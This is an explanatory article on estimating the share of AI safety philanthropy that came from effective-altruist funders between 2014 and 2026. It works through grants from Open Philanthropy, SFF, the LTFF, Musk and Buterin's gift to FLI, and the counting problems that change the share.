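# How much of AI safety philanthropy comes from effective altruist funders: the estimates from 2014 to 2026

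## What the share measures and how it is counted

AI safety is a field of research, policy work and training that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Some people in the field do technical work on problems such as alignment, which means designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions. Others study how governments should regulate AI or teach newcomers to do the research. Since the mid-2010s, a small group of philanthropists has paid for much of the field's salaries, computing power and offices.

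Several of those philanthropists have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that began around 2010. Its followers use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good with their money or careers. Members of one EA group, Giving What We Can, promise at least 10% of their lifetime income to charity. The movement also supports global health and farm animal welfare, but reducing the risk from advanced AI has become one of its main causes because many members think it could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction.

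Some grantmakers think too much of this money comes from one funder. *EA Funds organisational update* explains why EA Funds, a group of effective altruist grantmaking funds, wanted more distance from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, which was then paying all its operating costs. Staff at EA Funds hoped that small projects would depend less on a single funder and that people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

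### The main funders

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. They created it in 2011 and have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna. The foundation has no staff, so Tuna and Moskovitz rely on Open Philanthropy to research causes, investigate applicants and recommend grants. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has funded AI safety since 2015, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and took the name Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. For most of its history it worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of its communications director in Coefficient Giving's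 *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Good Ventures is therefore the donor, and Open Philanthropy is the grantmaker that chooses where the money goes.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF's staff call it a "virtual fund", in which they collect applications and organise their evaluation, and donors then decide what to give. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn's donations to another charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Other donors now use the same process. In the 2026 round, Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is listed with $482,000 from Tallinn and $1.36 million from Moskovitz. Someone counting by grantmaker would credit all of this to SFF, while someone counting by donor would credit 74% of it (1.36 ÷ 1.84) to Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy.

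The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is much smaller. It grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 and belongs to EA Funds. Its managers could support anything likely to improve the long-term future, but in recent years they have mostly funded work on AI risk. In August 2026 they announced that they would close the fund (*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*).

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which Stephen McAleese last updated in January 2025, puts the median AI safety grant at about $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for the LTFF. Open Philanthropy's mean grant was $1.67 million, more than six times its median, so a few very large grants make up much of its total.

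### The share and its boundaries

A tally is a published count of AI safety funding, by funder, by year or both. The share is a fraction taken from it:

Share = money from the funders in question ÷ all the money in the tally

The share may cover one organisation, usually Open Philanthropy, or all EA-linked funders, meaning every donor or grantmaker with documented ties to effective altruism. In some years these two shares differ widely.

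Missing money can make the EA-linked share look too high or too low, depending on its source. Suppose a tally holds $100 million, of which $60 million is EA-linked. If it omits $20 million from outside the movement, the true EA-linked share is 50% (60 ÷ 120), not 60%. If the missing $20 million is EA-linked, the true share is 67% (80 ÷ 120). McAleese's main chart mostly covers the major AI safety funds and leaves out smaller funds, academic grants, most individual donors and company spending, so he calls his totals "probably conservative". That description fits the totals but not the share, because omitting other funders overstates the major funds' share.

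Any tally depends on how it defines AI safety. In the narrow sense, AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including technical research, governance and training people for the field. The broad sense also includes work on present harms such as bias, loss of privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. McAleese chose the narrow sense because he thought that work was more neglected, and he said his analysis would therefore focus on EA funds and the leading AI companies. A commenter disagreed with his definition and argued that AI safety is a branch of research and development, plus the activities that support it, while public campaigning and government policy belong under a wider heading, "AI risk mitigation".

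A single funder's grants can fall both inside and outside AI safety. Of the $34.33 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, $3.6 million was for applications that targeted fairness alone and $1.5 million was for SecureDNA, a biosecurity project. McAleese estimated that about two-thirds of the LTFF's 2023 spending concerned AI.

The compiler must also decide which money counts as philanthropic. AI companies pay their own safety researchers out of revenue or investment, and governments fund university research on related subjects. Neither is a charitable gift, though both can fund the same kind of work as a foundation. Some funding combines philanthropic money with company or government money. The AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023, drew on Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as on philanthropists including Tallinn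 and Schmidt Sciences, the science funder of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The US National Science Foundation, a government agency, announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy.

The share also depends on who counts as EA-linked. The LTFF is an easy case, since its parent body described its ambition in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* as being an "exemplar of EA-in-action". Open Philanthropy's ties are also well documented. It ran a team to help the EA community grow, and two members of that team chaired funds at EA Funds while they worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn is harder to place. SFF describes its purpose as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life and does not present itself as an effective altruist body, but it has given money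 to the LTFF, and its 2025 round included $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. A compiler must also choose whether to classify money by the donor's ties or the grantmaker's. If a donor with no connection to the movement gives through Coefficient Giving, the money is EA-linked by the grantmaker's ties but not by the donor's.

### Four counting problems

Even people who agree on all these boundaries can get different figures from the same grants.

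Regranting, in which one fund passes money to another that makes the final grant, can put the same dollar in two sets of records. In 2023 the LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and made grants of $6.67 million. McAleese avoided the double count by removing these gifts from Open Philanthropy's figures. This gets the total right, but it credits the LTFF with money that Good Ventures supplied. As they close the LTFF, its managers plan to give about $0.9 million to a new AI fund and to distribute about $2.8 million more, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which Tallinn and Moskovitz are also donors. A dollar that began at Open Philanthropy could therefore appear in three sets of records. Double counting can also happen when two programmes with the same donor overlap. SFF's total of $21.29 million for the second half of 2023 includes $9.62 million organised by Lightspeed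 Grants, another Tallinn-backed programme, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, so adding the two programmes' totals would count that money twice.

A commitment is money that a funder has promised, often over several years, while a disbursement is money that it has paid. When SFF announced its $34.33 million for 2025, recipients had received $6.15 million of it, or 18%. Another $18.47 million was awaiting payment, and the remaining $9.71 million consisted of matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipients raised money from other donors. Some commitments are never paid, as happened at the FTX Future Fund in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. The Gates Foundation's *Committed Grants Database* lists commitments, whereas EA Funds publishes payout amounts, according to *EA Funds has a public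 grants database*. Adding up lists of both types mixes commitments with disbursements.

Multi-year grants distort the yearly figures even when the funder pays in full. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley. McAleese booked all of it in 2021 and named such grants as the reason Open Philanthropy's bars in his chart vary so much from year to year. Spreading the grant evenly would put $2.2 million in each year and move $8.8 million out of 2021, which is about two-thirds of the chart's average yearly growth in funding of $13 million. Counting disbursements does not always solve this, because a funder may pay the whole sum at the start.

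The last problem is that some grants are published late or not at all. Coefficient Giving usually lists a grant within a few months of making it, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, but it sometimes waits for the recipient's own announcement, and in rare cases it never publishes because doing so could endanger the recipient or weaken the work. It also asks recipients not to publicise a grant before payment, according to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions*. A tally of the most recent year will therefore tend to understate both the amount given by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, and its share of the total, and these figures can change if the tally is repeated six months later.

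### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, fund A gives fund B $4 million. B adds $2 million from its other donors and grants the full $6 million in the same year. A also promises a university laboratory $10 million over five years and pays it $2 million a year. Nobody else gives anything. All amounts below are in millions of dollars and refer to the first year.

| How the compiler counts | A's money | Other money | Total | A's share |
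|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds every grant by A and B; books the five-year grant in full | 14 | 6 | 20 | 70% |
| Removes A's gift to B from A's figures; books the five-year grant in full | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| Traces all money to its donor; books the five-year grant in full | 14 | 2 | 16 | 87.5% |
| Adds every grant by A and B; books one year's payment | 6 | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Removes A's gift to B from A's figures; books one year's payment | 2 | 6 | 8 | 25% |
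| Traces all money to its donor; books one year's payment | 6 | 2 | 8 | 75% |
| Traces all money to its donor; A has not yet published the five-year grant | 4 | 2 | 6 | 67% |

The grants are the same in every row, but the total ranges from $6 million to $20 million and A's share from 25% to 87.5%. The laboratory and B's recipients together received $8 million that year, $6 million of it from A, so 75% is the best figure for how much of the year's work A paid for. The 25% figure also comes from a defensible rule, but it measures the share of the money for which A chose the final recipients.

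Suppose A again gives B $4 million, and B again grants $6 million, in each of the next four years. Over the five years A supplies $30 million of $40 million, or 75%, whether the compiler counts A's $10 million grant to the laboratory entirely in the first year or spreads it over all five. But if the whole grant is counted in the first year, A's share by donor is 87.5% in that year and 67% in each of the others, so a reader comparing the first two years would see a sharp fall in A's importance even though its payments were the same in both. If A went bankrupt after its first payment to the laboratory, the tally of commitments would still include $8 million that the laboratory never received.

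### Where the figures come from

Most compilers start with funders' own grant databases, which give names, dates and amounts but cover only funders that choose to publish. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, sends the reports of its private funds directly to the donors, partly so that it can support confidential projects, as its staff explain in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. A compiler's copy of a database can also go out of date. A user of the *EA Grants Database*, a website that gathers several funders' lists, found no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although Coefficient Giving's own pages showed newer ones, and the developer then corrected it.

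US tax filings can fill some of these gaps, because charities and foundations report the grants they made in an annual return, Form 990 or 990-PF. The returns appear well after the year they describe, and individuals who give directly do not file them. They may also list an intermediary instead of the donor. For example, SFF keeps a donor-advised fund (an account from which a donor recommends grants) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which reports the grants made from such accounts.

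Recipients sometimes disclose gifts that no funder lists. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, and anyone compiling an estimate could learn of the gift only from the institute. But many recipients report nothing, or give their total income without naming donors. An anonymous gift also adds to the total for AI safety philanthropy, while the compiler has no good way to decide whether to count it as effective altruist money.

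Compilers estimate the rest. The Trace database from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, includes Manifund's best guesses for funders that do not report their donations. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the main funders, projects Longview's giving for 2026 by doubling the growth over half a year. It also warns that some money may appear in more than one row, and that its compilers do not know how much Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety grants it has not made public. These estimates include funders that would otherwise count as zero, but an error in the figure for a large funder can change the share by more than all the small funders combined.

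## 2014 to 2020: the first counts and the rise of Open Philanthropy

Sebastian Farquhar made the earliest of these tallies in February 2017 for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reprinted the post on its website as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar wanted to show how the field divided its effort between kinds of work and where it might have blind spots. He did not sort the money by donor, so his figures give a total but not the share that came from effective altruist funders.

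### How Farquhar counted

Farquhar started with the organisations that did the work and estimated how much each spent in a year on reducing existential risk from superintelligent machines, meaning the risk that they could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He included projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field named to him. If an organisation also worked on other subjects, he estimated the AI safety part from its list of projects. He left out near-term AI policy and computer scientists who worked on related problems, such as verifying that software behaves correctly, for reasons other than reducing this risk.

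His evidence varied in quality. For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he used the budget in its 2016 fundraising plans. For the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, he relied on a conversation. He marked a few other entries as guesses. Companies did not publish their safety budgets, so he estimated how many of their researchers worked on safety and multiplied by $300,000, a rough figure for one researcher's pay, overheads and computing.

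Farquhar also tried to count money when the work took place, not when a funder announced a grant. This mattered most for university grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded in 2015. Universities take months to release grant money, so he assumed the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later.

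| Spending ($ million) | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, academic | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research, industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research, nonprofit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | no figure |
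| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Farquhar's post has the ethics and outreach figures the other way round, but the data behind it match the order shown here.

In 2014 FHI and MIRI did almost all AI safety work. In an early survey, Open Philanthropy estimated their annual budgets at about $1.1 million each, or $2.2 million together. Farquhar's estimate of $1.75 million is lower, partly because FHI also studied other subjects. Spending roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016.

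Nonprofits did 39% of the technical research in 2016, companies 34% and universities 26%. MIRI did all of the nonprofit research. Across all kinds of work, including strategy and ethics, universities spent 44% of the money, nonprofits 32% and companies 24%, according to the labels in Farquhar's data. Much of the difference comes from FHI, which belonged to a university and mostly did strategy.

Farquhar called his estimates of company spending very rough, and the 2016 figure may be too high. His $1 million for Google's AI laboratory DeepMind would cover about 3.3 researchers for a full year at $300,000 each, but he noted that most of the three to four people on the team at the end of 2016 had only just arrived. He also warned that company salaries could exaggerate the field's growth, since several researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to companies, where they cost far more.

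The post has some inconsistencies. Farquhar wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his table shows 61% growth (from 0.93 to 1.50). He counted more than 50 organisations with AI safety programmes, but his data have 45 rows, several of which belong to the same university. The 2017 forecast is $9.09 million in the table and $10.5 million above the chart. About $1 million of the gap is the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, which he included only in the chart.

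He called the 2017 figures "a very loose guess" because he had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. The figures also excluded FLI's next round of grants and a planned centre under the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. He tried to avoid counting regranted money twice but thought he might not have succeeded.

### The money behind the budgets

Most of the new university projects in Farquhar's count began with a gift from Elon Musk. In January 2015, after an FLI conference in Puerto Rico, he pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). FLI planned to spend about $6 million of it on a first round of grants and invited researchers to apply.

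Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority that March. It says its staff read the applications to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), decided that $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded, and added $1,186,000. FLI received nearly 300 applications and funded 37 projects. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* lists the same gift, dated August 2015, so anyone who combined the two organisations' lists without checking would count it twice.

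Musk therefore supplied 83.5% of the first round ($6 million of $7.186 million) and Open Philanthropy 16.5%. Counting the whole round in 2015, when FLI awarded it, and adding Farquhar's $3.15 million for other spending that year would make Musk the field's largest donor in 2015. His share would be 58% ($6 million of $10.34 million) and Open Philanthropy's 11%.

Open Philanthropy had more influence on the round than its 16.5% share suggests. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff recalled that Dario Amodei, then one of their scientific advisers, sat on the review panel and argued for sending 11 proposals to the second stage. Ten went through and four won grants, and the staff doubted those four would have advanced without him. They also thought about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off until Open Philanthropy offered its money, although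 FLI might have funded some of them anyway by making other grants smaller.

In the same review, Open Philanthropy's staff counted eight grants from Musk's money to people or organisations in the EA community, plus one to CFAR and one to SPARC, a CFAR summer programme. The other 27 projects were mostly by university researchers.

Part of the FLI money paid for a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge, which Farquhar lists as the Strategic AI Research Centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) puts the grant at £1 million and lists both Musk and Open Philanthropy as its sources. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* puts it at $1.5 million, roughly the same sum at the exchange rate of the time.

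The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation with no particular connection to effective altruism, made the other large early grant. It gave £10 million over ten years for the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge University leads. The centre adds only $0.05 million to Farquhar's 2016 total and $0.50 million to his 2017 forecast because he counted spending, not awards. A count of commitments would have included more money from Leverhulme than from Musk's first round. The centre studies questions well beyond catastrophic risk, and Farquhar counted only its work on value alignment and policy.

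### How much of the 2016 money was EA-linked

Farquhar names the organisations and usually gives a source for each budget, which makes it possible to estimate the EA-linked share of a single year's total. The best year for this is 2016, the last before his forecasts begin. His rounded entries for that year add up to $6.54 million.

| Spending in 2016 | $ million | Who paid | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
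| FLI grants to 33 projects | 1.79 | Musk 83.5%, Open Philanthropy 16.5% | 1.49 outside, 0.30 EA-linked |
| MIRI's main budget | 1.75 | Many donors, including the public | Undetermined |
| DeepMind and Google Brain | 1.15 | Google | Company money |
| FHI, apart from the joint centre | 0.70 | Academic grants and other donors | Undetermined |
| Oxford–Cambridge joint centre | 0.50 | Musk 83.5%, Open Philanthropy 16.5% | 0.42 outside, 0.08 EA-linked |
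| OpenAI's safety researchers | 0.45 | Musk and other donors | Outside |
| FLI's own outreach | 0.08 | Several donors, including Open Philanthropy | Undetermined |
| CHAI, at Berkeley | 0.05 | Mainly Open Philanthropy | EA-linked |
| Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 0.05 | Leverhulme Trust | Outside |
| AI politics group at Yale | 0.02 | Unknown | Undetermined |

Several of these classifications are debatable. Open Philanthropy counts as EA-linked both as a grantmaker and through its donors, Tuna and Moskovitz. Forbes India attributes their early interest in AI to their embrace of effective altruism, although Tuna prefers to talk about the ideas and not the label. Musk counts as a donor from outside EA. Farquhar put OpenAI under industry, but in 2016 it was a nonprofit funded by donations, so its safety work belongs with the philanthropic money. FLI's outreach is classed as undetermined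 because it had several funding sources, including a $100,000 general support grant in March 2016 (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute — General Support*).

Subtracting Google's $1.15 million leaves $5.39 million of philanthropic spending. On the available evidence, about $0.43 million of it is EA-linked, $2.41 million came from non-EA sources and $2.55 million is undetermined. The EA-linked share is at least 8% (0.43 ÷ 5.39) and would be 55% (2.98 ÷ 5.39) if all the undetermined money were EA-linked. If Google's money is included in the total, the range is 7% to 46%.

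The result depends most on MIRI, which was one of the organisations that effective altruists concerned about AI most often supported, so the true share is probably well above 8%. Counting MIRI's whole budget as EA-linked, but none of the other undetermined money, gives 40% (2.18 ÷ 5.39). This is probably nearer the truth than either end of the range, but it relies on a guess about $1.75 million from donors whose names Farquhar did not collect.

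A compiler could also classify the money by grantmaker and treat FLI as EA-linked, which would add Musk's $1.91 million to the EA total and raise the EA share to between 43% and 91%. However, Open Philanthropy's staff placed only a minority of the grants within the EA community, which counts against this choice.

Open Philanthropy supplied only a small part of the 2016 total, however MIRI and FLI are counted, but its grants were growing. In 2016 it gave $5.5 million to help launch CHAI, its largest grant in the field until then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. FLI and the Leverhulme Trust also supported the centre. Farquhar's totals included little of this money because CHAI had barely opened.

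### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, payable at $10 million a year for three years. The three-year total was more than three times Farquhar's forecast of the whole field's spending that year. The blogger Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

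OpenAI had asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed to provide general support and have its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what the money bought. Its staff reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. They also noted that two of their technical advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

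Estimates of AI safety funding can differ on how much of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI they include. Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI spent most of its effort on advancing AI research in general. Farquhar's method would count only OpenAI's safety researchers, whom he expected to cost $0.45 million in 2017. An estimate based on Open Philanthropy's grant list would include the full amount, which is listed under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

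The calculation below adds the grant to Farquhar's 2017 forecast, leaving out the $0.45 million he forecast for OpenAI so that OpenAI is not counted twice. The forecast includes about $0.83 million of other Open Philanthropy money, made up of $0.50 million for CHAI and 16.5% of the $2 million that Farquhar expected FLI's grantees to spend.

| How the compiler treats OpenAI | Open Philanthropy ($ million) | All spending ($ million) | Open Philanthropy's share |
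|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.83 | 8.64 | 10% |
| Counts its safety researchers only, all paid by Open Philanthropy | 1.28 | 9.09 | 14% |
| Books one year's payment | 10.83 | 18.64 | 58% |
| Books the whole grant in 2017 | 30.83 | 38.64 | 80% |

The last two rows differ only in timing. The step from 14% to 58% matters more and comes from how AI safety is defined. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the field's money in 2017 only if general support for an AI developer counts as safety funding.

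Farquhar mentioned a $27 million centre with unspecified plans that the MIT Media Lab had just announced, but he left it out of his count. If that centre were counted in full along with the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy's share for 2017 would drop from 80% to 47% (30.83 ÷ 65.64).

Open Philanthropy's staff wrote on the OpenAI page that they disliked providing too high a proportion of any organisation's funding, but were comfortable in OpenAI's case because it had other large sources of money. They added that this was less true of their other grantees in the field. So by early 2017 some smaller AI safety groups already depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, though the staff gave no figures.

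In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Spread evenly, this comes to $1.25 million a year, or 63% of the $2 million budget that Farquhar forecast for MIRI in 2017. The actual percentage depends on how much MIRI spent.

### The Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy made a grant almost twice as large, giving Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Jason Matheny, a former director of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, led CSET.

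CSET analyses how new technologies affect national and international security. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures did the same with a further $8 million, mainly for CSET's work on AI and security. Under the funder's labels, all of this money counts as AI safety funding. Counting only work on catastrophic harm would mean estimating what fraction qualifies, as Farquhar did for organisations with several interests, and would exclude most of CSET's research on subjects such as cybersecurity.

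Other foundations gave CSET much less. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $2 million over 24 months, awarded in November 2019, for CSET's cybersecurity and AI programme. The Hewlett Foundation has no role in the EA movement. While both grants ran, Open Philanthropy's original grant was worth $11 million a year and Hewlett's $1 million a year. A later Open Philanthropy grant of $42 million took the centre's total funding past $100 million, according to CSET.

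### The 80,000 Hours estimate for 2019

The effect of the CSET grant on the 2019 share is harder to calculate, because nobody repeated Farquhar's count for that year. The nearest figure comes from Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit in the effective altruism movement. He estimated how effective altruist donors divided their money between causes in 2019. He did most of the work in early 2020 and published it in 2021.

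Todd put the total at $416 million, of which $40 million, or 10%, went to reducing risks from AI. Global health received $185 million. He concluded that it was unfair to say AI dominated effective altruism.

He averaged the giving to each cause in Open Philanthropy's grants database over 2017 to 2019, because its grants were large, irregular and often lasted three years or more. He then made what he called minor adjustments. To estimate other giving to long-term causes and to building the movement, he added up the donations of the medium-sized donors he knew about and rounded up to $30 million a year. He divided this between causes according to his impressions, and said the figure was especially uncertain.

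If Todd averaged the amounts in the database, Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI, MIRI and CSET contributed $29.6 million a year ((30 + 3.75 + 55) ÷ 3), or 74% of his $40 million figure for AI. Open Philanthropy would then have supplied at least that share of the movement's AI money, and its smaller AI grants and all other donors would account for the remaining $10.4 million.

Averaging over three years also overstates the five-year CSET grant, counting it as $18.3 million a year (55 ÷ 3) instead of $11 million (55 ÷ 5). Correcting this would lower Todd's $40 million to about $33 million.

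His figure can be used to test how including CSET changes the EA-linked share in 2019. Without CSET, about $21.7 million remains (40 − 18.3). The amount from outside the movement is unknown, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Assumed money from outside the movement | EA-linked share without CSET | With one year of the CSET grant | With the whole grant in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 68% | 77% | 88% |
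| $30 million | 42% | 52% | 72% |

If funders outside effective altruism gave $30 million, effective altruists would have given a minority of the total excluding the CSET grant, a narrow majority counting one year of the grant, and a large majority counting the whole grant in 2019.

### Why neither early estimate gives a share

Todd's $40 million covers only donors who explicitly gave under the banner of effective altruism, a boundary he admitted was vague, so it cannot give a share of the whole field. He wanted to compare causes within the movement, so he did not need to know what Musk, Leverhulme or Hewlett gave to AI safety.

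Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, estimated that total spending on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020 was between $10 million and $50 million. The range is wide, and the estimate does not break the spending down by donor.

Dividing Todd's estimate by Ord's does not give a reliable share. Todd's $40 million is 80% of Ord's upper figure and 400% of his lower one, and a share cannot exceed 100%. Even the corrected $33 million exceeds most of Ord's range. The two estimates describe different years, and Todd and Ord probably also differed about what to include. Open Philanthropy's database counts general support for OpenAI and all of CSET's research in full, but a stricter reading of existential risk would exclude much of both.

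Hilton's 2022 article for 80,000 Hours, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, gave a single figure of around $50 million for spending on reducing the worst AI risks in 2020. Compared with Todd's estimate, this again suggests that effective altruist funders provided about 80% of the money. But both figures come from 80,000 Hours, which knew effective altruist donors far better than it knew government agencies or traditional foundations, so the share is too high if its staff missed any outside money.

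## 2021 and 2022: cryptocurrency gifts and the loss of the FTX Future Fund

The largest gifts to AI safety in 2021 came from people who had made fortunes in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave $4 million to MIRI, which also received the anonymous gift of $15.6 million. Together these gifts were almost ten times the budget that Farquhar had forecast for MIRI in 2017. Buterin also gave FLI tokens with a paper value of $665 million, about twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety from 2017 to 2023. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by another cryptocurrency fortune, became one of the field's largest funders within months, but it collapsed that November.

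### Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute

Buterin had been given the tokens he donated. In August 2020 a developer using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu, a "meme coin", or cryptocurrency whose appeal comes mostly from a joke. Ryoshi said he had given Buterin half of all the coins (Fortune 2021). The price rose sharply in the spring of 2021, and that May Buterin gave much of his holding to charities, including a COVID-19 relief effort in India. Fortune questioned how much of the Indian donation could be converted into supplies. The same doubts applied to the gift to FLI, because selling a large part of a coin's supply pushes down its price.

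The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first announced a modest programme of $25 million in grants over several years, and credited Buterin and the Shiba Inu community (Gilgallon, *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, 2021). The programme covered existential risks in general, and FLI introduced it by citing the lessons of COVID-19 as well as the dangers of new technology. Part of the money went to PhD students working on AI, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022).

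FLI's tax filings and accounts show what became of the rest. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, which sets out the 2021 filing line by line, lists $665.9 million in non-cash gifts, almost exactly the reported value of Buterin's tokens. FLI then lost $123.6 million selling assets that year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. FLI's 2022 accounts show a further loss of $150.8 million on investments, some of it on assets FLI had not yet sold.

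| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Non-cash gifts received in 2021 | 665.9 |
| Loss on selling assets in 2021 | −123.6 |
| Loss on investments in 2022 | −150.8 |
| Value that remained | 391.5 |

By this calculation, FLI got about $390 million from the gift, or 59% of its paper value. The calculation assigns all the losses to Buterin's tokens and whatever FLI bought with the proceeds. This simplification is safe because FLI had only $2.4 million in net assets before the gift. At the end of 2021, it held $335 million in securities, $78 million in cash and short-term savings, and $124 million in "other assets", which were probably unsold tokens. A year later, it held only $28,400 in digital assets.

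### Where the money went

In 2022 FLI recorded $372.7 million in grants, and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. At least half of the grant money went to new foundations close to FLI, so the total does not show that Buterin's gift had reached the field. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a fundraising database profile, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. The grant records describe both as related to FLI. (The Lightcone Foundation is separate from Lightcone Commons, the donation platform.) Kindora dates these grants to 2025, but the foundations' own filings date them to 2022. Siviq gives the Lightcone Foundation's revenue that year as $163.3 million, and Cause IQ gives the Future of Life Foundation's as $25.0 million. Kindora's list does not account for most of the remaining $185 million.

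The Lightcone Foundation has since sent part of the money back. The table combines the 2021 filing with the Future of Life Institute's accounts for the later years. The sums received come from Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* for 2023 and 2024 and from the institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| Year | FLI's grants to organisations ($ million) | Received from the Lightcone Foundation ($ million) |
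|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13.37 | 0 |
| 2022 | 372.71 | 0 |
| 2023 | 9.20 | 4.25 |
| 2024 | 7.26 | 21.05 |
| 2025 | 26.72 | 45.20 |
| Total | 429.26 | 70.50 |

Adding up the grants column would count some of Buterin's money twice, first when it left for the Lightcone Foundation and again when FLI granted it to someone else. FLI's grants excluding 2022 total $56.6 million over four years. That total better reflects what other organisations received, though it misses any outside grants made in 2022 and still includes transfers to bodies that pass money on. Most of the 2021 figure is one such transfer, a $10 million payment to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". FLI's first accounts for 2023 showed $9.9 million in grants, but Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* reduced this to $9.2 million.

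Much of the gift is still unspent. The Lightcone Foundation had $147.7 million at the end of 2022, and Kindora's more recent figure is $174.4 million, even after the foundation made $46 million in grants over two years. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) treats part of the gift as an endowment. FLI's *Finances* describes Buterin as the institute's largest donor by far and says he has no role in its decisions.

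Not all of the grants were for AI safety either. In 2021 the only one with a clear AI purpose was $120,000 to The Future Society, a nonprofit working on the EU's AI Act. Of the $12.9 million that Kindora lists for recipients other than the two related foundations, about $2.8 million, or 22%, was plainly for AI. That included $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and $365,000 for work with CHAI. Other grants paid for a news project, research on nuclear war and the conservation of biodiversity. One grant of $161,865 went to Good Ventures for a machine learning fellowship programme, so anyone counting by grantmaker could credit that part of Buterin's money to Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

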